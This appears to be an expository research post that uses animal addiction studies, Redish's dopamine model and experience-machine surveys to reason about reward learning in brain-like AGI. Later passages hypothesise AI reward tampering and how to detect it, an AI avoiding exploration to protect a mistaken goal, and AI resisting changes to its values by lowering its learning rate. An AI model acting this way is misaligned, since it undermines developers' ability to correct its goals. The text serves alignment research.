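A history of drug use made little difference either. Lenoir and colleagues offered sweet water to 24 rats that had learned to prefer cocaine when the other lever gave nothing. Within ten days, all but two had stopped preferring cocaine. Another 11 rats could take cocaine for six hours a day over 18 days, and their daily intake rose from about 7 to 26 milligrams. Such escalation is a hallmark of addiction, yet none of the 11 preferred cocaine afterward. Ten more rats took cocaine freely for an hour just before choosing, and they also switched to sweet water.

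In *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats*, Cantin, Lenoir and colleagues (2010) measured how strongly rats preferred sweet water to cocaine by increasing only the number of presses required for sweet water. The rats became indifferent when sweet water required about eight times as many presses as cocaine. When it required 16 times as many, 10 of the 11 rats that had preferred sweet water chose cocaine. When both rewards required the same number of presses, the rats were indifferent only when the researchers diluted the sweet water to less than a hundredth of its usual strength.

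Cantin and colleagues also pooled five years of choice experiments from their laboratory. Of 184 rats, 16 (8.7 percent) preferred cocaine, and the share stayed below 15 percent even among those with the heaviest past use. The 16 drank as much sweet water as other rats when nothing else was on offer, so they did not dislike it. Three of them still preferred cocaine when they were kept hungry and offered sugar instead of saccharin. Hungry rats that didn't prefer cocaine would press the lever nearly twice as many times for sugar as for saccharin before they became indifferent between the sweet water and cocaine.

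An older measure of value had suggested the opposite ranking. In a progressive-ratio test, each reward requires more presses than the last, and the researcher records when the animal gives up. Rats worked about twice as far up this scale for cocaine as for sweet water, but the same rats then chose the sweet water over cocaine. Redish (2021), in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, suggests that the two tests engage different decision systems, with habit controlling the repeated pressing and planning controlling the choice.

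Cantin and colleagues found a simpler explanation for much of the contradiction. Cocaine is a stimulant, so as it builds up in the body it makes a rat press more, however much the rat values the next dose. When they added a ten-minute wait after each reward, the rats' effort for cocaine fell to about the level for sweet water. When they gave another group of rats, with months of experience, both levers but no rewards, the rats pressed the sweet-water lever more. But the wait only made the two efforts about equal, while rats given a choice still strongly preferred sweet water. Redish's explanation may account for the remaining difference.

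### Was the choice fair to cocaine?

Several features of these experiments might have put cocaine at a disadvantage, including its slower effect. The rats could drink the sweet water within two seconds of pressing but visibly reacted to cocaine only after about six. Lenoir and colleagues therefore delayed the sweet water by up to 18 seconds. The rats' preference for it fell slightly but did not reverse. This delay may have been too short, because dopamine in one part of the nucleus accumbens rises clearly only 30 to 40 seconds after a cocaine injection.

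The ten-minute gaps between choices may matter too, because they kept cocaine from building up and suppressing the rats' appetite for sweet water. A person with a supply of cocaine can take it without waiting between doses. The test of rats that took cocaine for an hour before choosing partly addresses this concern.

The speed at which a drug reaches the brain is a weaker objection. Samaha, Minogianis and Nachar (2011) write in *Cues Paired with either Rapid or Slower Self-Administered Cocaine Injections* that faster delivery can make a drug more addictive, though nobody knows why. Lenoir's injections took four seconds, which should have favored cocaine. The pattern of use could matter more. Kuhn, Kalivas and Bobadilla (2019) report in *Understanding Addiction Using Animal Models* that rats with intermittent access, which resembles human use more closely, become more motivated to get a drug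 than rats with long sessions. Lenoir's heavy users had long sessions, so they may not have wanted cocaine as strongly as a rat can.

The most troubling evidence comes from earlier studies in which most monkeys chose high doses of cocaine over food, even while losing a great deal of weight. The food was often unsweetened or required ten times as many presses, but in one study all the monkeys chose the highest dose over a sugar pellet that required the same number of presses. Lenoir and colleagues acknowledge that primates may be more susceptible to cocaine than rats. If so, the 94 percent figure is a poor guide to people, and there is even less reason to apply it to a machine.

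### Company as the alternative

Marco Venniro and colleagues offered rats a different alternative in *Volitional social interaction prevents drug addiction in rat models* (2018). Rats could press one lever for a drug or another to spend time with a second rat. The rats, including those that had taken a lot of the drug, overwhelmingly chose company over methamphetamine or heroin. The preference weakened when the researchers delayed the company or punished rats for choosing it.

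Alcohol gave nearly the opposite result. Augier, Schwabl and colleagues (2022), in *Wistar rats choose alcohol over social interaction in a discrete-choice model*, found that 28 of 32 rats preferred alcohol to time with a cagemate, two preferred company, and two had no preference. In a second group of 32, the companion was a stranger and half the rats lived alone for weeks beforehand. Isolation roughly doubled how often rats pressed for company, but every rat still preferred alcohol. Even when alcohol required many times as many presses, rats were slow to give it up.

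Yet the same laboratory, whose rats preferred alcohol to company, had found that only about 15 percent of over 600 rats chose alcohol over saccharin. The two laboratories' rats probably also differed in how much they valued company, since Augier's group-housed animals pressed only about eight times a session for it, compared with 34 for alcohol. Preference for a drug therefore depends on what the alternative is and how much the animal values it, so a rat's choice of company over heroin does not show that company protects against drugs in general.

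Experience can also strengthen or weaken these preferences. *Preventive Strength of Dyadic Social Interaction* (2017) describes mice that had come to prefer a compartment where they had received cocaine. Four 15-minute sessions in a different compartment with another mouse eliminated the preference, but four more sessions with cocaine could bring it back.

Many people know this line of research through Rat Park, an enclosure that the psychologist Bruce Alexander and his colleagues built in Canada in the late 1970s. Rats living there together drank much less morphine solution than rats kept alone in small cages. Later attempts to reproduce the result failed, including one that Bruce Petrie published in 1996. Morphine is also bitter, so taste may have affected how much the rats drank. The choice experiments are better evidence because they offer each animal both rewards, each for a known amount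 of work.

### How many people become dependent, and how many stop

Most people who try an addictive drug never become dependent on it. *Comparative epidemiology of dependence on tobacco, alcohol, controlled substances, and inhalants* (Anthony, Warner and Kessler, 1994) uses a survey of Americans aged 15 to 54 to estimate the share who become dependent. *Probability and predictors of remission from life-time nicotine, alcohol, cannabis or cocaine dependence* (Lopez-Quintero and colleagues, 2011) uses another American survey to estimate how many dependent people eventually stop meeting the criteria for dependence, and how long it takes for half of them to do so.

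| Drug | Users who become dependent | Dependent people who eventually stop being so | Years until half have stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | 32% | 84% | 26 |
| Heroin | 23% | not estimated | not estimated |
| Cocaine | 17% | 99% | 5 |
| Alcohol | 15% | 91% | 14 |
| Cannabis | 9% | 97% | 6 |

The recovery figures are probably too optimistic, because surveys miss people who have died and some of those counted as recovered will relapse. Still, the figures don't fit the idea that addiction is lifelong.

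Tobacco has the highest rate of dependence, but nicotine is only a weak reward in the laboratory (Jaffe, Pham and colleagues, 2014, *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor*). Cigarettes are legal and sold everywhere, and a smoker can take many doses a day without losing a job. The strength of a reward is evidently only part of what makes it addictive.

Cantin and colleagues note that the minority of rats that prefer cocaine resembles the minority of human users who become addicted to it. The resemblance is less impressive than it looks, because the share of rats that prefer cocaine depends on how much work the alternative requires. When the researchers increased that work, nearly all the rats chose cocaine. Cantin and colleagues also concede that many people who try cocaine may have escaped addiction simply because they didn't use enough of it.

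Heroin use in the Vietnam War is a better test of what happens after heavy use. The sociologist Lee Robins surveyed American soldiers who had used heroin regularly in Vietnam, some of them to the point of physical dependence. As Cantin and colleagues recount, about 90 percent stopped when they came home and did not start again. During the war, heroin was cheap and easy to get, and soldiers had few other ways to make life bearable. Going home changed the supply, the stress, the company and the surroundings at once, so we can't tell from the survey which change mattered most.

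Some patients with Parkinson's disease take drugs that replace or imitate dopamine for years. According to Cantin and colleagues, fewer than 10 percent of them start taking far more than they need despite serious side effects. Long exposure to extra dopamine is therefore not enough to make most people lose control of their drug use, though these patients start with too little dopamine.

Incentives affect drug use even in people who are dependent. People offered a choice between cocaine and money take less cocaine as the sum rises, and some treatment programs apply this by rewarding abstinence with vouchers. But in one study that Cantin and colleagues cite, dependent users chose cocaine more often than long-term users who weren't dependent, whatever the sum offered.

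### A reward that never becomes expected

In *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004), A. David Redish, a neuroscientist at the University of Minnesota, proposes how a drug's value could keep growing with use. He starts from the theory that dopamine carries the reward prediction error. Food stops producing an error once the animal expects it, but cocaine raises dopamine through its chemistry, whether or not the animal expects the drug. The brain would then register a better-than-expected result every time.

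Redish put this into the learning rule by adding a term, D, for the drug's direct effect on dopamine. Leaving out the discount, the error becomes

error = max(reward + next value − current value + D, D)

where "max" means the larger of the two quantities. However high the current value gets, the error can't fall below D.

Suppose the drug gives a reward of 1, D is 0.2, the learning rate is 0.1, and nothing of value follows. On the first use, the value is 0, so the error is 1 − 0 + 0.2 = 1.2 and the value rises by a tenth of that, to 0.12. On the second use, the error is 1 − 0.12 + 0.2 = 1.08, and the value rises to 0.228. The value passes 1 at the 18th use. From then on, the error is always 0.2, so each use adds 0.02 to the value.

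| Uses | Value with D = 0.2 | Value with D = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| 18 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| 50 | 1.66 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 2.66 | 1.00 |

The growth depends entirely on the lower limit. Without it, the error would be 1 − value + 0.2, which reaches zero when the value is 1.2. Learning would then stop, as it would for an ordinary reward 20 percent larger than before.

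In Redish's simulations, the agent chose the drug more often as it gained experience, but a large enough alternative could still draw it away. The agent also sought the drug less when the price rose, though the drop was smaller than for natural rewards. Both results fit the behavior of people, who respond to vouchers but less than one might hope. Redish thought it "highly unlikely" that a drug's value really grows without limit, since the brain adapts to the drug. When he made dopamine 1 percent less effective after each use, the values stayed finite and the agent behaved much the same.

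### How the model has fared

The model makes predictions that ordinary learning from a large reward does not. One is that dopamine in an experienced animal should rise both at the cue and when the drug arrives. Researchers have seen both surges in rats taking cocaine, but Redish's later review notes that they occur in different parts of the nucleus accumbens. *Disordered gambling* (2014) describes the evidence from people as more equivocal.

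A stricter test uses blocking, in which a rat that already expects food after a light learns little about a tone added to the light. Under the model, the error with cocaine is always at least D, so the tone should still gain value. Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler ran this test in 2007 and found that the first cue blocked learning about the second, as it would with food.

In another experiment in 2010, Marks and colleagues trained rats on two levers that gave equal doses of cocaine, then removed one lever and reduced the dose from the other. Redish's model predicts that even a smaller dose than expected should raise a lever's value, whereas in an ordinary learner the value should fall. The rats' behavior also did not fit Redish's prediction.

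Jaffe and colleagues argued that cocaine was the wrong drug for a blocking test because it slows the removal of dopamine and inhibits the firing of dopamine neurons, while nicotine increases the brief bursts of firing thought to signal the prediction error. They gave 134 rats either food or nicotine after a first cue, then added a second cue, and later let the rats press a lever to turn on the second cue alone. Among rats trained with food, those that had learned the first cue made 59 percent of their presses on this lever, compared with 69 percent for those that had not, so there was blocking. Among rats trained with nicotine, the figures were 57 and 55 percent.

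The apparent absence of blocking with nicotine is inconclusive. A rat would score 50 percent by chance, and the nicotine rats barely learned about the second cue even when nothing blocked that learning, so the experiment can't show whether a first cue would block it.

Jaffe and colleagues then looked at the seven nicotine rats that had pressed most for the first cue. These rats made 74 percent of their presses for the second cue, which Redish regards as the result his model predicted for a vulnerable minority. But the eight equivalent rats trained with food made 65 percent of their presses for the second cue, and with so few animals, a difference of that size could easily be chance.

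Experiments with light-activated dopamine neurons support the idea better. When experimenters make these neurons fire just as an expected reward arrives, rats learn about a second cue, which they would otherwise have been blocked from learning about. This shows that an artificial error signal can produce learning. It doesn't show that the value keeps growing, and in the mice that Pascoli and colleagues recorded, the dopamine response to the cue did not grow over a month of further stimulation.

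*A neurocomputational model for cocaine addiction* (2009) keeps Redish's basic idea but adds a baseline that rises with long-term drug use, and it correctly predicts blocking with cocaine. In the worked example, a baseline of 0.2, subtracted from every outcome, would cancel D and stop the drug's value from rising. It would also make ordinary rewards seem disappointing.

*Generalized cue reactivity in rat dopamine neurons after opioids* (2025) still calls the runaway-error hypothesis a leading one, but the hypothesis has failed its most direct tests as an account of what drugs do to most animals. It may still be true of a minority, though the evidence for that so far comes mainly from a few rats.

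### Learning or pharmacology

Several of the most alarming effects come from chemistry that a machine wouldn't share. Bozarth and Wise's rats starved partly because cocaine suppressed their hunger, and cocaine made Cantin's rats press harder without making them value the drug more. Tolerance and withdrawal also occur because the body adjusts to a chemical, and some people keep taking a drug mostly to avoid feeling ill.

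Cocaine can also impair the world model. In one test, rats learn that cue A comes before cue B, and later that B predicts food. A rat that can combine the two facts will expect food when it meets A. *The selective D3Receptor antagonist VK4-116 reverses loss of insight* (2024) reports that rats that had taken cocaine were still worse at this after four weeks without it, and that a drug that blocks one kind of dopamine receptor restored the ability. A large number in a reward register wouldn't damage the rest of a computer in this way, though very large rewards can make neural network training unstable.

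Gambling involves no drug, so an account of addiction that depends on D can't explain why some gamblers are unable to stop. Redish and his colleagues have suggested that the fault lies in how a learner sorts its experiences. In their simulations, a win raised the value of gambling, but a loss could lead the agent to conclude that it had been in a different kind of situation, so losses did little to reduce that value. Any learner that has to work out for itself which situations are alike could make this mistake, including a brain-like AGI. It might keep trying a strategy that once worked very well and treat each later failure as belonging to a different situation.

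Redish's review describes addiction as a symptom with several possible causes, some of which would be easier to leave out of a machine than others. People discount delayed rewards steeply at first and more gently later. One formula with this pattern divides a reward by 1 plus the delay in days. Under it, someone choosing between 10 units today and 15 tomorrow compares 10 with 7.5 and takes the 10. If both rewards are ten days further off, the comparison is 0.91 with 1.25, and the same person prefers to wait for the 15. A smoker can therefore sincerely plan to quit next week and still light up now. The textbook learning rule multiplies value by the same fraction at every step, which never produces this reversal, so a programmer would have to add the human version deliberately.

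Habit is harder to rule out. If an experimenter makes a food nauseating, a rat that plans will stop pressing a lever for it, but a rat acting from habit will keep pressing. Long training shifts animals toward habit, and several drugs seem to speed this up. Keramati and Gutkin (2012), in *Drug-dominated dopamine circuits spiral addicts down to a cognitive/behavioral conflict*, model how a drug could create a strong habit even while the person, on reflection, places a low value on the drug. An engineer might also let a machine store routine actions, because planning every action is slow, but the machine's planner could presumably override them. Holton and Berridge (2014), in *Addiction Between Choice and Compulsion*, argue that even people have some control here, since someone who can't direct their dopamine system may still be able to influence how it affects their actions.

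Habit also can't fully explain addiction. As Redish points out, someone who robs a store to pay for drugs is not following a well-practiced routine. Robbery takes planning toward a goal. This planning is the part of addiction most relevant to a brain-like AGI, which would use its capable planner to pursue whatever its value estimates favored.

Redish's equation distinguishes two ways an AGI could tamper with its own learning. If it overwrote its reward with the number 1,000, its value estimate would climb toward 1,000 and stop there. If it added something to the prediction error after the subtraction, as D does, the value estimate could grow for as long as the tampering continued. Prediction errors should average about zero in a familiar situation, so an engineer could watch for this second kind of tampering by looking for a steady positive error. Overwriting the reward would raise the error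 only temporarily, although a value estimate of 1,000 might stand out by itself.

The rats' preference for sweet water offers limited reassurance about either kind, because it disappeared when sweet water took enough effort to get. The useful work that people want from an AGI may take days of effort for each reward, far more than tampering would. Engineers can't assume that an AGI would still choose the work, and making tampering difficult would probably do more good than making the work slightly more rewarding.

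## People who refuse rewards they expect to enjoy

Many people turn down a drug they expect to feel good even though they have never tried it, unlike the rats that turned down cocaine, which had all tried it first. Byrnes, for example, has never taken cocaine. He is confident that it would give him very intense feelings, yet he feels more or less indifferent about taking it. If reward shapes what people want, it seems odd that someone can correctly predict a large reward and not want it.

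### What reward does to a learner

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argues that a reinforcement learner need not want the reward it receives during training. A reward makes the thoughts and actions that led to it more likely in similar situations. Textbooks often describe a reinforcement learner as an agent that tries to get as much reward as possible, and Turner, who wrote his doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning, used to believe this.

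Turner imagines a robot whose trainer presses a reward button each time the robot puts trash in a can. Each reward strengthens what the robot was doing just before, such as recognizing a wrapper or reaching for it. If the robot later works out that the button causes this strengthening, it could seize the button. But training has never strengthened any thought about getting the button pressed, so Turner sees no reason why seizing it would appeal to the robot.

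Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without getting reward. He accepts that a learner could become one. For example, someone who thinks "this pizza is going to be so rewarding" just before the first bite may come to care more about reward itself. But they were also thinking about the restaurant and the food, and those thoughts gain strength too.

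Mathematicians have proved that some reinforcement learners end up with the behavior that earns the most reward, assuming they keep trying every action in every situation. Such a learner would eventually travel across the world to take cocaine if the reward were huge, because that reward would raise the value of each step leading to it. A real learner that tried everything would soon kill itself, so the proofs don't apply to real learners. One reader objected that some people do travel abroad for easier access to drugs, but presumably most of them had already tried the drugs at home.

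The planning learners that Byrnes describes need not aim at reward either, because they go by their value estimates. A planner may know that an estimate is far below the reward it would actually get, but knowing this does not correct the estimate. (Some engineered planners score imagined outcomes with the reward function itself, and a later section covers these.)

### The arithmetic of an untried button

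In the earlier candy example, if candy brings a reward of 1 and "eating candy" already has a value of 1, the prediction error is 1 − 1 = 0. The value of the later idea "signal in my brain" therefore stays at 0, however often the person thinks of it while eating.

Suppose a learner can either press a button that delivers a reward of 10 or do a task that it values at 1.5. The learning rate is 0.1, and nothing of value follows the reward. The learner knows what the button does from reading the manual, but it has never pressed it, so the button's value is 0 and the learner does the task. Then it presses the button by accident.

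| Presses so far | Error on the latest press | Value of the button | What the learner now prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | the task |
| 1 | 10 | 1.0 | the task |
| 2 | 9 | 1.9 | the button |
| 3 | 8.1 | 2.71 | the button |
| 10 | 3.87 | 6.51 | the button |

The learner still goes back to work after one accidental press. After a second, it presses the button by choice, and each further press makes the button more attractive. With a learning rate of 0.2, a single accidental press would have been enough, because it would have raised the button's value to 2.0.

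The refusal therefore holds only while the learner has never or barely tried the button, and an accidental press becomes more likely over time. If the learner has a one-in-a-thousand chance of bumping the button on any given day, the probability of at least one press within a thousand days is 63 percent, and the probability of two or more is 26 percent.

*Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* gives two more reasons why a learner might not come to want its reward signal. Credit may go mainly to whatever the learner was thinking about slightly before the surprise, and the reward signal comes too late for that. Credit may also favor simple sensory features, such as a sweet taste, over abstract ideas about brains. Neither reason does much to keep a learner from wanting a button that triggers the reward, because the learner sees the button just before the reward arrives.

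A learner might also credit the reward signal early on, before anything else predicts the reward. Suppose a child's first taste of candy coincides with the thought of feeling good, and the ideas of candy and feeling good always share the credit equally. Each ends up with a value of 0.5, adding up to the reward of 1, and the child has a weak wireheading drive. If the value of feeling good grows in proportion to the amount expected, a button expected to give ten times as much would be worth 5 before anyone had pressed it, well above the task. Even a weak drive could therefore end the refusal, depending on how value scales with the expected amount. Byrnes suggests that designers find the concept of the reward signal in an AGI's world model and fix its value at neutral, but he leaves open how they would find it.

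### Staying away on purpose

A learner needs no foresight to be indifferent to a reward it has never tried. Byrnes, however, avoids cigarettes because he doesn't want to get addicted. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), he calls this "deliberate incomplete exploration". Exploration, which means trying new actions and entering new situations, is incomplete when the learner never encounters some situation that its reward function would rate highly. This is deliberate if the learner avoids the situation because it predicts that the experience would change its desires, and it doesn't want them to change.

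This requires a world model that includes the learner itself. The learner in the example could predict that after two presses it would abandon the task. Because it currently values the task, any plan that includes pressing the button looks bad to it, and it might cover the button to prevent accidental presses. Its designer would welcome this, provided the task was the one the designer wanted done.

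An AI with the same foresight would protect a bad goal. Suppose the makers of an AI that handles customer complaints rewarded it for closing them, and it came to want complaints closed whether or not anyone had solved the problem. The makers notice and start giving large rewards for real solutions. The AI predicts that earning one of these rewards would make it start to want solutions and close fewer complaints. It doesn't want to close fewer complaints, so it avoids trying the careful work that would earn the new rewards. The AI reasons as Byrnes does about cigarettes. Other researchers call something similar "exploration hacking", a name that Byrnes finds misleading because the behavior can also preserve good goals.

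Byrnes thinks a capable AI would resist changes to its desires by default. He compares such an AI to a man working on a long nuclear disarmament project who is offered a drug that would leave him blissfully content with the world as it is. The man refuses because the project would suffer. But Byrnes doesn't think such resistance is inevitable, since people often welcome the way their desires change with age and consider themselves wiser for it. He concedes that they may just be rationalizing something they can't prevent.

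An AI might be able to prevent unwanted changes to its values by turning down its own learning rate, or by building a tool that inspects each change and reverses the ones it dislikes. People can do little of this, so if we judge by human behavior, we will probably underestimate how well an AI could protect its goals. The goals it protected would depend on which ones it learned first, and perhaps on chance events in training.

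Someone who refuses cocaine for life shows goal misgeneralization, because their values never come to match what their reward function would reward. A designer could remove the mismatch by letting reward correct the learner's values indefinitely, but the learner would then eventually exploit every flaw in the reward function, including the button. Byrnes says he has no elegant solution to this dilemma.

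### The experience machine

In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they wanted while they floated in a tank, believing it was all real. He expected most people to refuse it. Many philosophers took this refusal as proof that people care about living in the real world as well as about how their lives feel. If they are right, people who refuse the machine are turning down an enormous reward so that they can live in the real world.

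The philosopher Dan Weijers put Nozick's offer to 79 first-year students, and 66 of them preferred reality (*Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, 2013). According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, about a third of those who refused gave reasons that conflicted with the scenario, such as a fear that the machine would break down. Others cited responsibilities to other people.

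Felipe De Brigard had already asked the reverse question in 2010. He told students to imagine that their whole life so far had taken place in such a machine, and asked whether they wanted to leave. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, he told some students nothing about the real life awaiting them, others that they were really in a maximum security prison, and others that they were really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco.

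Weijers then tried to eliminate the preference for the existing situation. He asked students to advise a stranger, Boris, who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and had enjoyed that half far more. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) gave online participants a version in which Boris would be equally happy either way. In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) offered people a machine for themselves, and told a separate group that their family and friends had all entered machines of their own.

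| Scenario | Participants | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's offer | 79 | 16% |
| Already in the machine, nothing known about real life | 24 | 46% |
| Already in the machine, real life is prison | 24 | 87% |
| Already in the machine, real life is wealth in Monaco | 24 | 50% |
| Boris, happier in the machine | 82 | 55% |
| Boris, equally happy either way | 81 | 10% |
| Clearer version of Nozick's offer | 140 | 42% |
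| The same, with family and friends in their own machines | 101 | 68% |

De Brigard concluded that people are attached to the life they have, whether or not it is real. If they cared most about reality, nearly everyone in his study should have chosen to leave the machine, but 59 percent chose to stay when he stressed that life outside would be nothing like their life so far. His groups were small, though, and leaving also meant losing everyone they knew. When the philosopher Basil Smith ran a similar version on a more varied group, 71 percent chose to stay.

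Attachment to the status quo seems to explain some of the refusals but not most of them. The share choosing the machine rose by about 40 percentage points between Nozick's offer and the first Boris scenario, and Weijers ran intermediate versions to divide up this rise. Clearing up distractions in the wording added 16 points, having people choose for a stranger added 12, and having the stranger already spend half his life in the machine added another 12. Only the last change isolates the status quo, although people may also be less attached to a stranger's current life than to their own.

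Relationships matter at least as much. When family and friends had all gone into their own machines, acceptance rose by 26 points. Participants would never see the real people again whether or not they entered a machine themselves, so they had much less reason to stay in reality. Some apparent attachment to the status quo may therefore be attachment to particular people.

Rowland's result suggests that people also care somewhat about reality itself, since 73 of his 81 participants chose reality for Boris when both lives were equally pleasant. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that participants had no option to say both lives were equally good. Rowland replies that only one of the 73 gave an explanation along those lines. Still, even a very faint preference would decide the choice when everything else is equal. Together with the first Boris scenario, the result implies that many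 people value reality but would give it up for enough pleasure.

The answers also shift with details that shouldn't matter. Löhr (2019), in *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, notes that some people who refuse the machine would advise a stranger to enter it. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, suggests dislike of risk as another possible explanation. In another study, 29 percent accepted the machine and 53 percent accepted a pill in its place, though a pill, unlike the machine, leaves the person in the real world.

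We would expect a learner whose values come from experience to be attached to the status quo. Such a learner values what has already rewarded it, such as a spouse or a line of work, and a new machine hasn't rewarded it yet. Someone who had grown up in the machine would value their life there, which is roughly the situation De Brigard's students imagined. However, the surveys can't show what people would choose after a real trial. Weijers asked participants to imagine that they had already tried the machine and found it far more enjoyable than ordinary life, but imagining a trial doesn't make people value the machine more. People who had actually spent a week inside might accept much more often.

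### Hunger strikes

Hunger strikers have eaten thousands of meals, so inexperience with food can't explain why they refuse it, and hunger makes food more rewarding than usual. In 1981, Irish republican prisoners in the Maze prison in Northern Ireland stopped eating to demand treatment as political prisoners. Prison staff kept leaving food within their reach, but ten of the prisoners died after 46 to 73 days without eating.

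A learner that wanted only reward would not starve itself to death, because death ends all reward. These men evidently had no strong wireheading drive. One of their demands was the right to wear their own clothes, so the goal they died for was clearly learned. It outweighed food, one of the strongest innate rewards, although hunger pangs usually fade after the first few days of a fast.

It is harder to say whether the learned goal alone caused this. Fellow prisoners and a large movement outside admired the strikers. Bobby Sands, the first to die, won a seat in the British Parliament while fasting. Byrnes has discussed the similar case of a revolutionary who dies under torture instead of giving up a secret. He says that keeping the secret brings pain but also satisfies the wish to be liked and admired, and that "the social rewards are real rewards too." In his view, the prisoner does whatever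 is more motivating on balance.

On this account, a hunger striker could find it rewarding each day to imagine what his comrades would think of him, and painful to imagine giving up. The strike would then set a social reward against the reward of eating, both of them evolved, and his learned goal would determine what counted as honorable. But this explanation can fit almost any sacrifice, because one can always suppose that the social reward was large enough. A secret hunger strike would be a better test, though it would leave little evidence.

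Hunger strikes to the death are also rare. The prison held hundreds of republicans, and the ten who died were all volunteers. Another thirteen strikers survived, several because relatives approved medical treatment after the men lost consciousness. The strike shows that a learner shaped by reward can hold to a goal even when that means dying, but it is no reason to expect most learners to do so.

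### Could a smarter learner come to want reward anyway?

Christiano also doubts that reward explains human goals, but he objects to Turner's argument because a learner that understands its situation could follow the rule "do what I expect to be rewarded". Training should favor this rule over "do the task", since it earns more reward whenever doing the intended task isn't the most rewarded action.

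Suppose a robot cleans 100 rooms, and in five of them the person grading it mistakenly rewards a room that only looks clean. A robot that wants clean rooms and cleans properly may miss the reward in those five, while one that thinks about what the grader will reward could earn it in all 100. If the robot sometimes tries to do what the grader will reward, each of the five mistakes pushes it a little further toward caring about reward.

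Byrnes replies that a learner may already want clean rooms by the time it is clever enough to see the difference. It could then avoid the cases that would change what it wants. Christiano answers that this would work only if the reward had matched the task perfectly until then, which is a very strong condition. His objection seems most serious when training is long and grading mistakes are frequent, because the learner has then already collected mistaken rewards many times.

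Another critic doubts that a learner would settle on wanting its reward button pressed. On this view, a stupid learner might enjoy watching videos of the button, a smarter one would want someone to press the real button, and one smarter still would notice the wire that runs from the button to its own reward circuit. Byrnes answers that the videos would bring no reward, so a learner that kept learning would lose interest in them. He thinks it could understand the wire perfectly and still leave it alone, because short-circuiting it would stop the button from working and make the learner stop caring about the button. He agrees that the learner would probably become addicted if it did short-circuit the wire once.

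The critic suspects that people refuse drugs because evolution has already done much of their learning, an advantage an engineered learner would lack. Byrnes knows of no case in which evolution changed the brain's learning method to prevent this kind of cheating, and thinks that changes to the reward function would have been enough. Nobody has evidence that settles the matter.

### Drugs that people disapprove of

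People refuse some drugs far more often than others. In the American survey from the early 1990s that estimated rates of dependence, about 92 percent of respondents had tried alcohol, 76 percent tobacco, 46 percent cannabis, 16 percent cocaine and 1.5 percent heroin. Everyone who has used one of these drugs was once unfamiliar with it, so unfamiliarity alone evidently doesn't stop people from trying them. People seem much more willing to try drugs that others around them accept, though the drugs also differ in legality, price, danger and supply.

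Someone who grows up hearing that heroin ruins lives may assign it a value of −2, while a drug they know nothing about has a value of 0. This difference matters for machines because engineers often give learners a bonus for trying new things. With a bonus of 2, a learner would choose an untried button worth 0 over a task worth 1.5, but it would not choose a button worth −2, because the bonus would only raise that to 0. A machine with such a bonus and no reason to rate the button below 0 might therefore treat it more as people treat alcohol than as they treat heroin.

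Social rewards may also explain why people turn down pleasures that nobody would punish them for. Byrnes imagines secretly offering a mathematician the answer to a famous problem, so that the mathematician can take the credit. Some would accept, but he thinks the others would refuse because admiration under false pretenses doesn't feel good to them. This relates to his Approval Reward hypothesis, which a later section covers. A machine with behavior-only rewards would have no such social reward.

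Indifference to an untried reward is the part of human refusal most likely to carry over to brain-like AGI, because it comes from value estimates and credit assignment. It would also be the easiest part to lose, since one or two accidental exposures could end it. Deliberate avoidance would be more robust, but a learner can't practice it until it can predict how an experience would change it. Turner says parents should likewise keep cocaine out of the crib until a child can understand addiction. Designers would need to check a young AGI's goals before it acquired this foresight, because afterward it could use it to stop them from correcting a mistaken goal.

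## Animals whose learned behavior parts from what now rewards them

Someone who refuses a drug they have never tried is acting on values that the drug has had no chance to change. Behavior can also diverge from what is rewarded in animals that know the reward well. Rats have kept working for food that made them sick, rushed toward a cue they had always avoided, and repeatedly returned to an object that shocked them. Trained raccoons and pigs have neglected the tasks that earned them food. Different parts of the learner seem to be responsible in each case, and a machine might have only some of those parts.

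### Working for food that makes a rat sick

In 1981, the psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. They then let some of the rats eat pellets away from the lever and injected them with lithium chloride to make them ill. After several rounds of this, these rats ate far fewer pellets. Finally, the rats went back to the lever, which now delivered nothing.

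Because the lever gave no pellets during the test, the rats could not discover there that pressing led to something nasty. To press less, a rat had to combine two facts it had learned separately, that pressing produces pellets and that pellets are disgusting. The rats did press less, so they had evidently been pressing to get pellets. Psychologists call this procedure outcome devaluation.

In experiments published in 1982, Adams trained rats to press a lever for food pellets and varied the amount of training. Rats that had made 100 rewarded presses pressed less once the pellets had made them ill, but rats that had made 500 kept pressing even though they no longer wanted to eat the pellets. Their pressing had become a habit, triggered by the sight of the lever regardless of what pressing now brought.

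The usual explanation is that the brain has two ways of choosing actions. Suppose pressing a lever has always brought a food pellet worth 10, and illness then lowers the pellet's value to −5. A planning system predicts that pressing will bring a pellet now worth −5, so the animal stops. A habit system stores only how good pressing has been, not which outcome made it good. Its value for pressing stays at 10 until further presses disappoint. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, explain why a brain might have both. Planning works well with little experience but requires a lot of computation, while stored values take longer to learn but can be used immediately.

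They also suggest that some overtrained animals may still be predicting an outcome, but a vaguer one. Over long training, the prediction of a particular food might blur into "something tasty", and linking one flavor to illness would not change that prediction. Similarly, a person who smells cooking in the street can feel hungry without knowing what the dish is. If this is right, a machine without any habit system could make the same mistake when its world model predicts only a broad category of outcome and one member of that category has become undesirable.

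The number of presses may matter less than whether the animal experiences how pressing more or less changes what it gets. Dickinson argued in 1985 that habits form because a well-trained animal works so steadily that it no longer has this experience. Short training can also produce a habit if pressing faster hardly increases the food, and long training doesn't always produce one. *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* (2022) describes 44 rats that pressed a lever for alcohol. After at least 100 training sessions, they still pressed less if they had just drunk alcohol, though some had become less sensitive to this over time and others more.

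### Trying to create habits in people

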